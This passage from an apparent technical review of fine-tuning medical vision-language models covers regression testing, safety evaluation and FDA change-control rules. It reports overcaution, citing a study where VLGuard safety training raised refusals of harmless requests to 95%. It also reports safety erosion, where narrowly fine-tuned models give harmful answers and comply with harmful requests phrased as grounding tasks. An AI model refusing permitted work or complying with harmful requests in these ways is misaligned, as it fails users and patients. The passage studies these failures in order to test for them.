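Medical fine-tuning has mixed effects on safety. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese medical conversations, the text model Qwen3-8B scored 5.60 for safety, and a medical model derived from it scored 4.50. The 32-billion-weight versions scored 6.40 and 4.85. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports better safety in one family of medical models, UltraMedical, and worse safety in three others. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model with better medical scores is also safer.

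### Testing refusals with images and other answer formats

A safety test that uses only text can miss most of the damage. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, fine-tuned the 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 on racially stereotyped answers about photographs of faces. These answers were harmful by design, unlike the data in the previous experiments. A second model then rated the fine-tuned model's answers to unrelated questions from 0 to 100, where higher is worse. With LoRA at rank 128, the mean score was 41.2 on text questions and 70.7 on questions with images. At rank 8, the scores were 1.2 and 39.1, so a text-only test would have found almost nothing wrong. Some of the gap may be due to the two sets containing different questions. Further training on harmless answers reduced the damage but did not remove it.

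Whether a model refuses also depends on the kind of answer requested. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that refused 78.0% of harmful requests phrased as ordinary questions about an image, but only 9.7% of harmful requests to locate something in the image. Safety training that covered both forms raised the rates to 92.9% and 96.5%. A model updated to give coordinates or robot movements may therefore comply with harmful requests for those outputs, even if it still refuses the requests it refused before.

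Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. VLGuard, a 2024 dataset of safety examples with images, is often used to restore refusals. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* cites an earlier study in which training Qwen3-VL on VLGuard raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 21.0% to 95.0%. A test made up only of harmful requests would not detect this problem.

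### A regression test before redeployment

A regression test checks that a new version of a piece of software still does what the old one did. For a fine-tuned vision-language model, the developer should set limits on how far performance may drop before seeing the results, because it is easy to find reasons afterwards why a particular drop doesn't matter. The limits below are examples, and the right ones depend on how serious a mistake would be.

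| Area | Measure | Example limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old domains | Accuracy on each domain, same questions for both versions | Loss of no more than 3 points |
| General skills | Held-out benchmarks unlike the new data, scored strictly and leniently | Loss of no more than 3 points on each |
| Grounding | Accuracy with the image minus accuracy without it | Gap shrinks by no more than 3 points |
| Confidence | Calibration error, and unfamiliar inputs flagged at the deployed threshold | Error of at most 5 points, at least 90% flagged |
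| Refusals | Harmful requests answered and harmless requests refused, with and without images | At most 1% and 5% |

The limits for confidence and refusals apply to the new model alone, because comparing it with the old model cannot reveal faults they share. Methods that preserve old behaviour make such faults more likely to survive. Distillation copies the teacher's mistakes along with its skills, and scaling confidence to CLIP's range preserves any overconfidence CLIP has. Chen and colleagues found this problem in their own method, where the previous model had already given the right answer for the wrong reason in 10.2% of the high-drift answers they checked.

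For the old domains, both versions should answer the same questions. Suppose a developer has 1,000 of them:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 760 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 140 |

Accuracy falls from 82% to 80%. With $b = 60$ answers that became wrong, $c = 40$ that became right and $n = 1{,}000$ questions, the standard error of this change is

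$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{99.6}}{1000} \approx 1.0 \text{ point}$$

If the same 1,000 questions are asked before and after the update, a 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of about 4 points to almost no loss. The standard error would be larger, about 1.8 points, with two separate sets of 1,000 questions. The measured loss is only 2 points, but the update hasn't met the 3-point limit because a true loss of 4 points is still plausible. With 4,000 questions and the same pattern of changes, the largest loss in the interval would be about 3 points, right at the limit.

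The average also does not show that 100 verdicts changed, because the net loss was only 20. Someone should read the 60 new errors, because if 15 of them concern the same rare tumour, the update has a serious fault that a loss of 2 points does not suggest. But some changes may be random, since many generative models sample their answers. Running the old version twice shows how many verdicts change without any update.

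Detecting rare failures requires large tests. If a model answers none of 100 harmful requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 requests with no failures. Running many tests, however, makes false alarms more likely. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%, so the developer should decide in advance which failures call for a second, larger test.

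### How the FDA treats updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease. A significant change to such a device normally needs a new application. Since a change in the law in December 2022, manufacturers can instead ask the agency to approve certain future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The agency set out its recommendations in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts:

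- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists a small number of specific changes that it can test.
- **Modification protocol.** It explains how it will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate performance and release the update, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand.
- **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and says how it will reduce the risks.

The manufacturer can release an update without a new application if the update is on the list and the manufacturer follows the protocol. In the 2024 text, the FDA gives failure to meet the acceptance criteria as an example of a deviation from the plan. Releasing a significant change that failed those criteria would probably require a new application, and the agency can seize devices or go to court over violations. The agency also advises that test data should be independent of the training data and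 generally come from different sites. That would rule out the common practice in research on forgetting of taking training and test questions from the same dataset.

The plans can cover retraining on more data of the same kind or support for a new model of scanner. However, the device must keep its intended use, and the FDA thinks most changes to the conditions it is meant to diagnose or treat are hard to judge in advance. A company that wants its pathology model to read chest X-rays as well would therefore probably need a new application. The agency also suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on what a device can change automatically.

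Rules for generative models are still under discussion. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use them and asked for comments on topics such as evaluation before approval and monitoring afterwards. The agency has received more than 500 responses with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.
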